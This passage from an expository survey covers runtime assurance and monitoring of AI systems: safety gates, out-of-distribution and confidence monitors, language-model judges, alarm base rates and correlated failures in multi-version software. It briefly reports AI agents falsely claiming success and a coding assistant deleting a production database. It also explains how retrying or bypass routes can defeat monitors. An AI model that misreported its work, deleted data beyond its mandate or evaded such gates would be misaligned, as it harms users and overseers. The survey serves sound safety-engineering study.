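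Auto GCAS can rely on one manoeuvre that engineers verified in advance. For some systems, engineers cannot verify a fallback in advance because a safe response depends on many moving objects or comes from another neural network. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proposes checking each fallback plan just before the system might need it.

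At each step, the untrusted controller proposes a command, and a second untrusted controller extends it into a complete plan that ends somewhere safe. For a car, the plan might be to hold speed for 0.2 seconds, then steer to the side of the road and stop. A trusted decision module simulates the plan. If the plan stays safe throughout and afterwards, the system carries out its first command and stores the rest. If the plan fails or the check takes too long, the system follows the stored part of the last plan that passed.

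Mehmood and colleagues prove that this system stays safe whatever either controller proposes, if it starts with a safe plan and the decision module accepts only safe plans. A module that rejected every new plan would also satisfy this theorem, so they prove a second one about usefulness. It shows that the untrusted controller keeps full control under three conditions: its commands always leave a way to recover, the planner always finds a safe plan when one exists, and the decision module accepts every safe plan.

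In one simulation, 15 F-16s had to cross a circle at the same time. Neural networks alone caused a collision, but with the decision module all the aircraft crossed while staying at least 1,500 feet apart. They flew in a pattern similar to a roundabout, which nobody had programmed.

This design relies on the model of the physical world, rather than the fallback, to be trustworthy. If the road is icier than the simulation allows for, a plan can pass the check and still end in a crash. The decision module can allow for a range of conditions, but then it has more to compute and will reject more plans.

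### When a model can keep trying

Many AI systems generate several proposals and use one that passes a check, or try again after a rejection. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) show in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* that either practice can defeat a monitor that seems accurate on individual proposals. They call the untrusted part of the system the generator and the check the gate.

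Suppose a gate wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe proposals, and a generator submits one unsafe proposal after another until the gate accepts one. If the gate's errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of k proposals is

1 − (1 − 0.05)ᵏ

If the gate has a 5% chance of making a mistake on each proposal and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistake is 40% for 10 proposals and 92% for 50. Ordinary retrying is enough to raise the chance this much, even if the generator is not trying to get past the gate. If the gate makes the same mistake on all the proposals or none, the chance stays at 5%. In the worst case, it is 5% times the number of proposals, or 50% for 10.

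A designer could keep the total below 5% by allowing at most 10 tries and requiring an error rate of 0.5% on each proposal. This works whether or not the errors are independent, but a stricter gate will usually reject more safe proposals too. Without a cap on tries, no error rate above zero is low enough if the errors are independent.

Wan and colleagues solve the problem by certifying a whole set of actions at once. Before each decision, the gate calculates which actions the system may take, and the gate's designers limit the chance that this set contains any unsafe action, meaning one that would take the system outside the safety envelope. A generator cannot choose an unsafe action from a set that contains none, however many attempts it makes, but if the set does contain one, some possible generator will choose it. The worst-case chance of carrying out an unsafe action, over all possible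 generators, therefore equals the chance that the set contains one.

For the car, the gate might calculate which accelerations keep the car inside the envelope. If the sensors place the obstacle between 31 and 37 m away, the gate allows only accelerations that are safe at every distance in that range. It would reject holding a speed of 15 m/s for 0.2 seconds, because that could bring the car to 28 m from the obstacle, which is outside the envelope. Poorer sensors widen the range, so the gate allows fewer accelerations and the car brakes more often. The car is no less safe as long as the true distance is within the range.

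Over a whole run, the guarantee is

chance of crossing a safety limit ≤ Γ + Σε + η

where Γ is the chance that the estimated range ever fails to contain the true state, ε is the chance at each step that the gate miscalculates the set, and η is the risk left over from the design, including the fallback. A fixed calculation that is correct by design makes every ε zero. If Γ and η are each 1 in 10,000, at most 2 runs in 10,000 cross the limit, whichever model is in control.

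This guarantee is consistent with the driving experiment by Terrosi and colleagues, in which a monitor prevented a smaller share of crashes for a better-trained network. Their monitor braked when an obstacle was close, with no guarantee that braking would still work, so the network could enter states from which the monitor could not rescue it. A gate that meets Wan and colleagues' conditions keeps the system out of those states. It also limits the product of failure rate and miss rate, although the miss rate itself can vary. With such a gate, Model B from the opening example would stay within the limit on harm however unpredictable it was, but a worse model would trigger the fallback more often.

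### When the gate cannot distinguish two states

A gate cannot be both safe and useful if an action is safe in one state and unsafe in another, and the gate's information is the same in both. Wan and colleagues express this as a bound:

α + β + δ ≥ 1

Here α is the chance that the gate allows an unsafe action in the dangerous state, and β is the chance that it blocks the action in the safe state. The third term, δ, measures how well the gate's information distinguishes the two states, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly).

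An AI agent that pays invoices may receive some fraudulent ones. If these look exactly like the genuine ones, δ = 0, and a gate that lets through 95% of genuine invoices must also let through at least 95% of fraudulent ones. With δ = 0.8, that minimum falls to 15%. Letting through 95% of genuine invoices and at most 1% of fraudulent ones requires δ of at least 0.94.

A better algorithm cannot overcome this limit, which comes from the available information. More data helps only if it differs between the two states. Otherwise, designers can exclude the dangerous state in advance, for example by allowing payments only to suppliers that staff have already checked. They can also restrict the agent to actions that are safe in both states, such as preparing a payment for a clerk to confirm, or have it hand over to the fallback.

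### Whether the untrusted controller still needs assurance

Wan and colleagues conclude that developers can retrain or replace the generator without a new safety argument, as long as they don't change the gate, the state estimate or the fallback. ASTM's drone standard similarly lets designers use software that has not gone through normal aviation assurance, including machine learning, if the monitor, switch and fallback have gone through it. But ASTM tells designers not to use runtime assurance to make up for a poor design.

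*Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023), published by NASA, makes stricter recommendations. It recommends that the monitor be simpler than the function it watches and as independent of it as possible, so that the conditions that make the function fail do not also disable the monitor. Engineers should verify that the fallback is safe from any state in which the monitor might invoke it. The untrusted function should still meet all the usual assurance requirements, because the parts may interact in dangerous ways that nobody foresaw.

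Brat and Pai have the better case in practice, because real fallbacks sometimes fail. If a fallback fails once in every 1,000 uses, a controller that needs it every 10,000 hours will have an accident about every 10 million hours, while one that needs it every 100 hours will have an accident about every 100,000 hours. Their requirement is hard to meet for a large neural network, because aviation assurance normally assumes that engineers can trace the software's behavior to its requirements. Developers could at least measure how often a new model triggers the fallback and withdraw the model if the rate rises.

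Runtime assurance also adds components that can fail and gives attackers more to target. Hobbs and colleagues advise against it where a simple controller would be enough or where engineers can verify the main controller exhaustively.

### Which preconditions language-model agents meet

The method works only if designers can specify the hazard, the monitor can observe the relevant state, there is enough time to act, nothing can bypass the gate, and the fallback is safe. Auto GCAS largely meets these conditions. Wan and colleagues say their theorem covers language-model planners, among other generators, and Narayanan and Kapoor propose circuit breakers, fail-safes and least privilege for AI agents. How well such proposals meet the conditions depends mostly on what the agent does.

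Specifying the hazard is the hardest part. An airline could write a rule that caps each refund at the most the ticket allows, which would stop some of the wrong refunds that Rabanser and colleagues found. No such rule can identify bad advice or a subtle flaw in a program. Another AI model would have to judge those outputs, and because it would sometimes be wrong, an agent that keeps retrying could eventually get an unsafe output past it. Learned detectors of unusual inputs or outputs can also flag harmless cases and miss harmful ones that look normal.

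Software's state is in some ways easier to observe than a car's, because a gate can read an account balance or a file's permissions exactly. But the records may not include the fact that matters. The agent in Faisal's example deleted a file that another team still needed. If a file in use and an abandoned one look the same in the records, the problem is the same as with the invoices. The gate could still allow the agent to move the file to other storage, which is safe in both cases if the other team can still open it there.

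Software agents usually allow more time for a safety check than physical systems do. A car at 15 m/s travels 7.5 m in half a second, whereas a refund can usually wait a minute. The check still has to come before the action. A circuit breaker that halts an agent after its tenth suspicious deletion does not prevent the first nine, so it suits harms that build up gradually. Least privilege works better for deletions because it blocks the action in advance.

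Designers can stop an agent from bypassing the gate by making the gate its only way to act. This is practical for an agent with a few narrow tools, such as one for refunds and one for bookings. It is much harder for an agent that can run arbitrary commands, since it may write a program that does the same thing as a blocked tool. Designers can also create a bypass themselves. Wan and colleagues warn against skipping the check when the model reports high confidence, because a model that always reports high confidence would never be checked. Auto GCAS deliberately lets the pilot override it, which is reasonable because an alert pilot may have information that the system lacks. Giving an untrusted model the same override would remove the safety guarantee.

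For many tasks, a safe fallback is to stop and ask a person. But stopping can do harm if the agent is halfway through moving a database or if a customer's flight is about to leave, and some fallbacks in other fields have caused accidents. Where software can undo an action, designers can define the safety envelope as the states from which the software can still restore what was lost. A gate on Replit's coding assistant could have refused to delete the production database unless there was a recent, tested backup that the assistant could not access. That check would work even if nobody knew why the assistant tried to delete the database. Nobody can reliably take back an email or a published secret, so the gate has to classify these actions correctly before they happen.

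## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

In some tasks, a monitor has no physical quantity, such as a stopping distance, to compare with a limit. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) describes an emergency braking system that should stop a car for a pedestrian but only slow it slightly for another moving vehicle. A laser can measure the distance to either but cannot tell them apart. A neural network can distinguish them in camera images, but the network is the component that needs checking, so the monitor has to estimate whether the network's answer is wrong.

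Most monitors of this kind calculate a score and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold. A looser threshold catches more failures but raises more false alarms. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) tests a monitor that steps in when an AI agent gets stuck in a loop. At a strict threshold, the monitor raised no false alarms but caught only 11.3% of failures. At a looser one, it caught 85.2% of failures, and 86.4% of its alarms were correct.

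### Inputs unlike the training data

An out-of-distribution detector flags inputs that differ too much from the model's training data. For example, a street-scene model might receive an image of a dog when it has no label for dogs, or a pedestrian detector trained on summer images might receive images of people in winter coats. Some detectors use only the input and measure simple properties such as an image's brightness. Others use the network's activations (the numbers its layers compute) and score an input by how far its activations are from those of the training data. Developers can set the threshold without any examples of failure, for instance by treating the most extreme 1% of training values as out of range.

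That makes these detectors attractive against failures nobody has seen. But unfamiliar inputs don't always cause errors, and models also make errors on familiar inputs. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) shows both with a small image classifier. Doubling the brightness of its test images lowered its accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%. A detector that rejected all the brightened images would have discarded about four correct answers for every error it stopped. Even on its training images, the most familiar inputs possible, the classifier got 127 of 50,000 wrong.

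Guérin and colleagues then asked how many errors a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would catch. They simulated one using the known origin of each image and tested it with two networks and 27 sets of unfamiliar images. It did best on images of things the classifier had no label for, where every answer is wrong. Even there, it missed more than 7% of the errors in over half of the tests, because the classifier also made mistakes on familiar images. It did worse on altered images, such as blurred or deliberately manipulated ones, and rejected many that the classifier had got right. A better detector can't fix this, since the simulated one already separated familiar from unfamiliar images perfectly. Guérin and colleagues therefore recommend evaluating monitors by the errors they catch.

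### Low confidence

A confidence monitor reads the model's output. An image classifier gives each possible label a raw score, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The simplest monitor raises an alarm when the highest probability is too low. The conversion loses some information, however. With three labels, raw scores of 10, 5 and 5 give the first label a probability of 98.7%, and so do raw scores of 5, 0 and 0. A variant called the energy score keeps the difference:

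energy score = log(Σ exp(raw score))

This is 10.01 in the first case and 5.01 in the second, so a monitor could flag only the second.

To set the threshold, developers commonly choose the value at which the monitor accepts 95% of the model's correct answers on familiar data. This fixes the false alarm rate at 5% on such data, whatever the miss rate turns out to be. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, got a better balance by choosing the threshold that maximises

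√((1 − miss rate) × (1 − false alarm rate))

A monitor that rejects everything scores zero on this measure. F1, a more common measure, depends on how often failures occur in the tuning data. In 116 of 864 trials, it led to a threshold that rejected every image.

*Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) describes a similar monitoring procedure for language models, which scores each token of an answer. Whoever deploys the monitor sets a limit on one kind of error, chooses the lowest threshold that stays within that limit on one set of answers, and keeps the threshold fixed for a second set. The procedure counts early warnings separately from alarms in general, because an alarm after the failure may be too late to prevent harm.

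No threshold on confidence can catch a confident mistake. Neural networks make plenty of those, as Ferreira and colleagues note.

### Three monitors for landing an aircraft

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, compared three monitors on a network that finds the runway in images taken during a landing approach. They trained the network on synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. The network made an error on 20.2% of the test images, partly because the researchers required a very accurate outline of the runway.

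The first monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and angles were within the range specified for a landing, without using the image. The second measured the image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied its pixels are) and amount of edges, and rejected the image if any of the four was extreme compared with the training images. The third used the values in the network's last layer before the output. It had stored the range of these values for correct detections in the training data as a set of boxes, and it rejected detections whose values fell outside them.

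Dario and colleagues give their results as shares of all images. Dividing by the number of wrong and correct answers gives the following.

| Monitor | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Error rate on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Position and angles | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Network's last layer | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
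| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors cut undetected errors from 20.2% to 10.5% of all images, mostly because they rejected 41% of the images. Rejecting 41% at random would have cut undetected errors to 12.0%. The first two monitors rejected correct answers almost as often as wrong ones, so being outside the expected conditions was a poor sign of error on this test. Dario and colleagues chose simple monitors to illustrate the three types, and they conclude that monitors that reject so many good images aren't ready for safety-critical use.

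They also damaged the test images in five ways, each at three levels of severity. With heavy noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of images and the image-property monitor rejected every one, while the last-layer monitor caught only 6% of the errors. With heavy fog, the image-property monitor rejected 95% of images although the network was right on 71%. With a medium frosted-glass blur, the network's error rate nearly doubled to 38.6%, but the image-property monitor caught only 16% of the errors, presumably because this blur barely changes the four properties.

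### Models trained to predict failure

A failure predictor is a separate model trained to recognise when another model is likely to be wrong. Its developers run the original model on labelled data, mark where it succeeded and failed, and train the predictor on those examples. Earlier predictors for object detectors learned from the average accuracy on each image, which can hide a single missed object. *LFA* (2026), a predictor for automated driving, instead learns from labels that mark an image as an error if the detector missed any object in it.

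Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, built a predictor that flags photographs in which an object detector has missed a person. Such failures are silent because the detector returns nothing for the person it missed. They ran YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, on 64,115 photographs and marked a photograph as unsafe if YOLOv8 missed anyone in it. Their predictor takes YOLOv8's internal activations and a representation of the same photograph from DINO, a general-purpose vision model, and converts each into a vector of 64 numbers. It is trained so that the two vectors point in the same direction when YOLOv8 has found everyone and in different directions when it has missed someone. The predictor raises an alarm if the cosine of the angle between the vectors falls below 0.843, the threshold that gave 5% false alarms on photographs set aside for tuning.

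The design sensibly defaults to raising an alarm on strange inputs. If either network processes an image incorrectly, the two networks' vectors should be unrelated. Unrelated vectors in 64 dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so the score should be low and trigger the alarm.

The predictor worked well on ordinary photographs. YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people in all the photographs and 84.5% of those in the photographs the predictor accepted. Three detectors of unfamiliar inputs raised the figure only to 65.1–65.5%. Zimmermann and colleagues then applied the same threshold to six unfamiliar kinds of image, including cartoons, sketches, tattoos and bad weather. The share of people found rose only from 29.1% to 34.2% on average. The predictor therefore cut the share of people missed in accepted images by more than half on familiar images but by only 7% on unfamiliar ones. The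 paper's conclusion gives 85% for both, which contradicts its own results. On sketches, two of the detectors of unfamiliar inputs did better than the predictor.

A predictor can also use data from more than one moment. *TRIM* (2026) monitors a car's LiDAR object detector by tracking its activations over successive frames. It distinguished failures better than an otherwise identical monitor that used one frame at a time.

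A predictor learns the mistakes of one particular model, so it depends on that model even more than the emergency braking in Terrosi and colleagues' experiment did. Its developers will probably have to retrain it when the model changes.

### Language models as judges

When the output is a conversation or a series of actions, the monitor is often another language model. It reads some or all of the record, compares it with written instructions, and gives a verdict, usually with a confidence level. Developers can act on every verdict or only on those that meet a minimum confidence.

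A judge can only detect faults that affect what it reads. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, simulated a customer-support desk and inserted single faults into correct runs, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. Four of the six kinds of fault left the final reply to the customer unchanged. A judge that read only the request and the reply flagged 34–76% of the faults of these four kinds, but it flagged the matching fault-free runs just as often, so it could not tell the two apart. When the same model read every step and had instructions to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 fault-free runs.

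That judge still missed most of the invented promises that Mohammadi added to some replies, using four different sentences. The judge flagged one of the sentences all 8 times it appeared but flagged the other three only once in 42 combined appearances. In its written reasoning, it often discussed the reply without checking whether the promise was true. The judge was a small model (14 billion parameters), and stronger judges may well do better.

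Judges also have trouble detecting when an agent wrongly reports success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested five judge models under several sets of instructions on customer-service tasks. The best combination of model and instructions rated a false report as more suspicious than a true one only 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are now old.

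Sometimes the judge detects a problem but the system does not act on it. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied their own company's food-ordering agent. Its quality gate passed all 100 conversations in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the judge noted suspected bugs in 125, mostly about carts and order confirmations. But its scoring form had no category for such problems, and the gate responded only to crashes and a few fixed checks, so improving the judge would not have helped until its findings were connected to the gate.

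### Why a safer model makes alarms less informative

Suppose a monitor catches 95% of failures and has a false alarm rate of 1%. Over a million tasks, the number of real alarms depends heavily on how often the model fails.

| | Model fails once in 10,000 tasks | Model fails once in 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 100 | 10,000 |
| Failures caught | 95 | 9,500 |
| Failures missed | 5 | 500 |
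| False alarms | 9,999 | 9,900 |
| All alarms | 10,094 | 19,400 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 0.9% | 49% |

The monitor is identical in both columns. With the worse model, about half of the alarms are real. With the safer one, about 10,100 alarms contain 95 real failures, so anyone who checks them will find more than a hundred false alarms for each real one and may stop looking closely. In general,

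share of alarms that are real = (failure rate × share caught) / (failure rate × share caught + success rate × false alarm rate)

For half of the safer model's alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,500.

The safer model is still better overall, with 5 missed failures instead of 500, but false alarms make up a larger share of its harm. If 1 needless intervention in 1,000 does harm, as in the example of Models A and B, false alarms cause about 10 harms per million tasks in both columns. That is trivial compared with the worse model's 500 missed failures, but twice the harm from the safer model's misses. The monitor is still worth having, since it cuts the safer model's total from 100 harms to about 15. If the model improved until it failed less than once in 95,000 tasks, the monitor would cause more harm than it prevented. Developers who install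 a better model should therefore reconsider the threshold.

Real monitors already have this problem, even where failures are much more common. *HALLMARK* (2026) evaluates language models that look for faulty citations in research papers. If 2% of citations are faulty, only 4% of the citations that GPT-5.1 flags are actually faulty. *RESCUE* (2026) examines a monitor that caught 87.9% of a robot's failures and had a false alarm rate of 7.25%. The robot failed on 13.7% of attempts, so roughly two alarms in three were real. But stopping and resetting the robot at every alarm would have been worthwhile only with a false alarm rate below 1.01%, because each false alarm would have stopped an attempt that was going to succeed.

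A small test cannot show that a false alarm rate is low enough. Mohammadi's step-by-step judge raised no false alarms on 100 fault-free runs, but that result is consistent with a true rate of up to 3.6%. If 5% of runs contained a fault, between 55% and 100% of its alarms could be real.

### Failures the monitor was not tuned on

All these rates come from failures that somebody had collected or created. To find out how far they apply to unforeseen failures, Dang and colleagues tested 24 monitors of image classifiers on nine threats, including new kinds of object, blur and deliberate attacks. For each threat, they set the threshold using familiar images alone, or familiar images plus examples of that threat, the other eight threats, or all nine. The monitors did best when tuned on familiar images and the threat they would face, but nobody has examples of an unforeseen failure to tune on. When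 each method was compared at its best settings, thresholds based on familiar images alone did as well as or better than those that also used the other eight threats, apparently because such a mixed collection spreads out the scores and moves the threshold away from the right place for any one threat.

Developers can run a similar test on their own monitor. They leave one type of failure out of both training and tuning, measure the miss rate on that type, and repeat this for every type they know. This gives a better estimate of how often the monitor will miss unfamiliar failures than testing it on types it has learned from. The worst result is more useful than the average, because nobody knows which of the known types the next failure will resemble. Even the worst result is not an upper limit, because failures that no one has thought of may be harder to detect than any the engineers listed.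 *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) notes a similar limitation in a monitor with one detector for erratic movement and another for lack of progress. Those two categories may not cover every failure, and the method does not guarantee detection.

Fault injection tests a safeguard by causing failures on purpose. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes an example with a simulated self-driving car. The researchers recorded the network's actions on an empty road and replayed them on a road with obstacles, so the car behaved as if it had not detected them. This tests whether the safeguard stops the car, regardless of why a real network might miss an obstacle. The method suits safeguards that measure the surroundings independently, but it is a weaker test of a monitor that reads the network's activations, because those may look different in a real failure.

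Injected faults may also be easier to catch than real ones. In Mohammadi's experiment, the step-by-step judge caught 44 of 50 runs that the researcher had cut short. When a language model ran the support desk, it stopped too early in 13 runs, and the judge caught only 6. The seven it missed ended with a reply that sounded like a solution, which the injected faults never did. The difference is large, although 13 runs is a small sample. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) tests monitors that learn only from healthy runs, which avoids tuning them to known failures, but it tests them on four kinds of injected fault, a deliberately narrow selection from the 14 kinds in one catalogue.

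A monitor's miss rate on known failures is best treated as an underestimate for unknown ones. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) found that the size of the gap depends on what the monitor checks. The paper studied programs that AI agents wrote for tasks such as playing arcade games or managing a computing service. The agents had instructions to include checks on whatever their programs relied on. The researchers then changed the environment in ways the agents had not seen during development. In four of five kinds of task, the checks missed at least half of the resulting failures. In a game where a submarine rescues divers, one program checked that reaching a diver added one to the number on board. When the researchers made the divers swim away, the submarine never reached one, so the check never ran and the program failed without an alarm.

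A general monitor that learned the usual range of many measurements from 20 normal runs missed 0–18% of failures in three of the tasks. But it also reacted to harmless changes, raising alarms on 52–69% of the programs that still worked. A much simpler rule did better overall. It raised an alarm when the number of successes in a run, such as rescued divers, fell below half the usual level. Like the F-16's ground-collision system, this rule doesn't depend on what caused the failure. It missed 7–9% of failures in the same three tasks and raised alarms on at most 11% of the programs that still worked.

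*Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) offers some support from robotics. Its monitor, trained without examples of failure, rated failed attempts as more suspicious than successful ones about 91% of the time. The figure fell to 79% when the monitor judged individual moments.

Many programs have no way to check whether they succeeded. In one of Cao and colleagues' tasks, the program compiled a daily report but couldn't check whether the report was correct. The general monitor missed 61% of failures on this task, and the agents' own checks missed 89%. The researchers then added a paragraph to the instructions saying that only an alarm would call the agent back to repair its program. With this paragraph, OpenAI's Codex wrote checks that compared answers from separate sources, and these missed no failures. Three open models given the same paragraph still missed 84–100%.

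## Whether separate safeguards fail together

Every monitor misses some failures, so engineers often add a second safeguard to catch what the first one lets through. How much this helps depends on whether the safeguards fail in the same situations. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) consider ten layers of protection that each fail 1 time in 10. If the layers fail independently, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. But if they always fail in the same situations, they fail together 1 time in 10, which is no better than a single layer.

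Real safeguards fall somewhere between these extremes. Two layers are independent if the failure of one doesn't make the failure of the other more likely. Having separate teams design them doesn't guarantee independence, because both teams may find the same things difficult. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause defeats several supposedly separate safeguards.

### How hard inputs link separate failures

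In 1985 Eckhardt and Lee worked out how much damage shared difficulty does, a result that Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, summarises. Imagine all the programs that different teams might write for the same task. The difficulty of an input is the share of those programs that would fail on it. If two teams work separately, the chance that both their programs fail on a particular input is its difficulty squared. Averaging this over all inputs gives

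P(both fail) = (mean failure rate)² + variance of difficulty across inputs

Independence predicts only the first term. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, which is hardly ever true.

Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program independently has a 10% chance of failing on a hard input and never fails on the rest. Each program then fails on 1 input in 1,000. If failures were independent across all inputs, two programs would both fail on 1 input in 1,000,000. But they both fail on 1 in 100 hard inputs, which is 1 in 10,000 of all inputs, or 100 times as often. Adding a third program makes a joint failure only ten times rarer, rather than the thousand times its overall failure rate would suggest. This happens even if nobody knows which inputs are hard, so engineers can badly overestimate how reliable a set of safeguards is without making any visible mistake.

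Littlewood and Miller extended the result in 1989 to programs that come from different development processes. Each process has its own pattern of difficulty, and the formula becomes

P(both fail) = (first mean × second mean) + covariance of the two difficulties

A covariance can be negative, so deliberately different designs can fail together less often than independent ones would. In the example, suppose the second process also finds 1% of inputs hard, but a different 1%. The two programs then never fail together. If half of the hard inputs are the same, both programs fail on 1 input in 20,000, which is 50 times the rate predicted by independence. To get down to that predicted rate, the two sets can share only 1% of their hard inputs.

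Bishop describes a case of negatively correlated failures from an experiment with programs for shutting down a nuclear reactor. Two programs had faults in similar functions, but one fault could only produce a wrong 1 and the other only a wrong 0. The right answer was always 0 or 1, so the two were never wrong at the same time.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system runs all the programs and takes the majority answer. Its advocates assumed that the programs would fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities, who were not allowed to discuss the work with each other, wrote 27 programs that decided from radar data whether to launch a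 missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more, checking 241 results per test against a trusted program.

The programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, when their individual failure rates would have led to about 126 such tests if failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. The shared faults in the preliminary analysis all appeared at both universities. In one of them, more than one programmer checking whether three points lay on a straight line forgot that the angle between them could be 180 degrees as well as zero. Two programs with this mistake failed 231 and 37 times, and the first failed on every test that the second did.

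The experiment started a long argument with Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and some of his former students. They objected that the students in the experiment had used a casual development process, that the testing was inadequate and that the task was too small to allow much diversity. In their own experiment with six flight-control programs, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

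In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults does not show how often programs fail together. In their experiment, four programs wrongly compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, but this mistake caused two or more of them to fail on the same test only eight times. Other faults looked unrelated but still caused failures on the same inputs. The critics had published no failure rates for their flight-control programs, so nobody could tell whether those programs failed independently. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics later tested 20 programs and also rejected the hypothesis that they failed independently.

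Knight and Leveson were right on the main point, but how far programs depart from independence varies with the task. Bishop thinks the interceptor task may be close to a worst case because of the way it combines conditions. Suppose a program outputs "yes" if any of several conditions is true. A mistake in one condition has no visible effect while another condition is true, so unrelated mistakes in two programs tend to show up on the same inputs, when all the other conditions are false. If the correct output is "no" on 1 input in 10, this alone can make joint failures about ten times as common as they would be if the programs failed independently.

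Voting also removed most of the failures. A single program in the Knight and Leveson experiment failed on about 700 tests in a million, and a majority vote of three failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, their published failure counts imply that the vote would have failed about once in a million tests. Assuming independence would therefore have underestimated the vote's failures by a factor of about 40. Bishop reports a smaller gain in the NASA experiment, where a vote of three failed a quarter as often as one program, and a 13-fold gain in a later flight-control experiment with better specifications and heavier testing. Knight and Leveson objected to relying on the method for the extreme reliability that airliners need, but they never claimed it was useless.

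### Programs written by AI agents

Hiring 27 programmers is expensive, but an AI agent can write another version cheaply. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the interceptor experiment with five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 entry tests. On the million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently.

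Most of the failures came from geometry errors. The specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points. When the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle can contain them. Different agents made this mistake, and it appeared in programs in all three languages.

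The table shows average failures per million tests. The last column is calculated from the failure rates of the individual programs, and its values for the AI-written programs are approximate.

| | One program | Three programs voting | Three voting, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students' programs | 702 | about 40 | about 1 |
| AI-written programs | 387 | 131 | less than 1 |

Ron and colleagues call their result the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. Voting cut the average number of failures by two thirds, and 68% of the possible groups of three never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. But one very bad program caused more than half of the failures. Discarding it would have lowered the average for a single program to 173, so much of the gain came from outvoting that one program. Voting did little to prevent failures from a mistake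 that many programs shared. The 95th percentile fell only from 429 failures to 419, and no group of three failed more than 419 times. The average for groups of three, 131 failures, is almost exactly what we would expect if 18 programs shared a fault that broke the same 419 tests, because any group containing two of them would fail all of those tests. The programs from one agent, OpenAI's Codex, had no failures, but nobody could have known that without a trusted program to check against.

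A single task, and one known for its difficult geometry, is a narrow basis for a general conclusion. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used 224 programming-contest problems, twelve models and five languages. They discarded programs that failed three basic tests and counted a problem as solved only if the program, or the majority vote, passed every remaining test. They then calculated

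share of possible gain = actual gain from voting / gain expected from independent failures

Single programs solved 88% of problems on average, and votes among five programs solved 91%. If the programs had failed independently, voting would have solved roughly 95%, so the actual improvement was 44% of the possible gain. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Mixing languages helped a little, and changing the prompt made almost no difference.

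No combination beat the best single model. The strongest pair of models reached 97% with three-program votes, while one of the two, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, reached 98% alone. Programs also failed together more often on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size, which weakens the case for diversity as protection against unusual situations. Different symptoms did not reliably indicate different faults. On one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had made the same reasoning error. However, the study left out the largest models of its time, and stronger models had more distinctive failures.

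Programs are less likely to fail together when they come from very different sources. In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) tested pairs drawn from AI-written programs and thousands of programs that people had submitted to a contest website years earlier. They counted a pair as failing only if both programs failed. On one task, where each program failed about 1 time in 10,000, a pair of human-written programs failed 168 times less often than a single program, a pair of AI-written programs 3,345 times less often, and a mixed pair 6,342 times less often. If the programs had failed independently, a pair would have failed 10,000 times less often.

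Littlewood and Miller described this effect. Human programs failed about 43% of the time on three quarters of that task's tests, while programs from commercial models failed about 2.5% of the time on the same tests. Some pairs of one human and one AI program failed together less often than they would have if their failures were independent. On another task, though, when the programs in mixed pairs each failed 1 time in 100,000, both failing together was only 407 times less likely than one failing. With independent failures, it would have been 100,000 times less likely. The most extreme figures depend on a few remaining faults in nearly perfect programs. A pair can achieve these gains only if the system can tell which program is right or can safely stop when they disagree.

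### Errors that language models share

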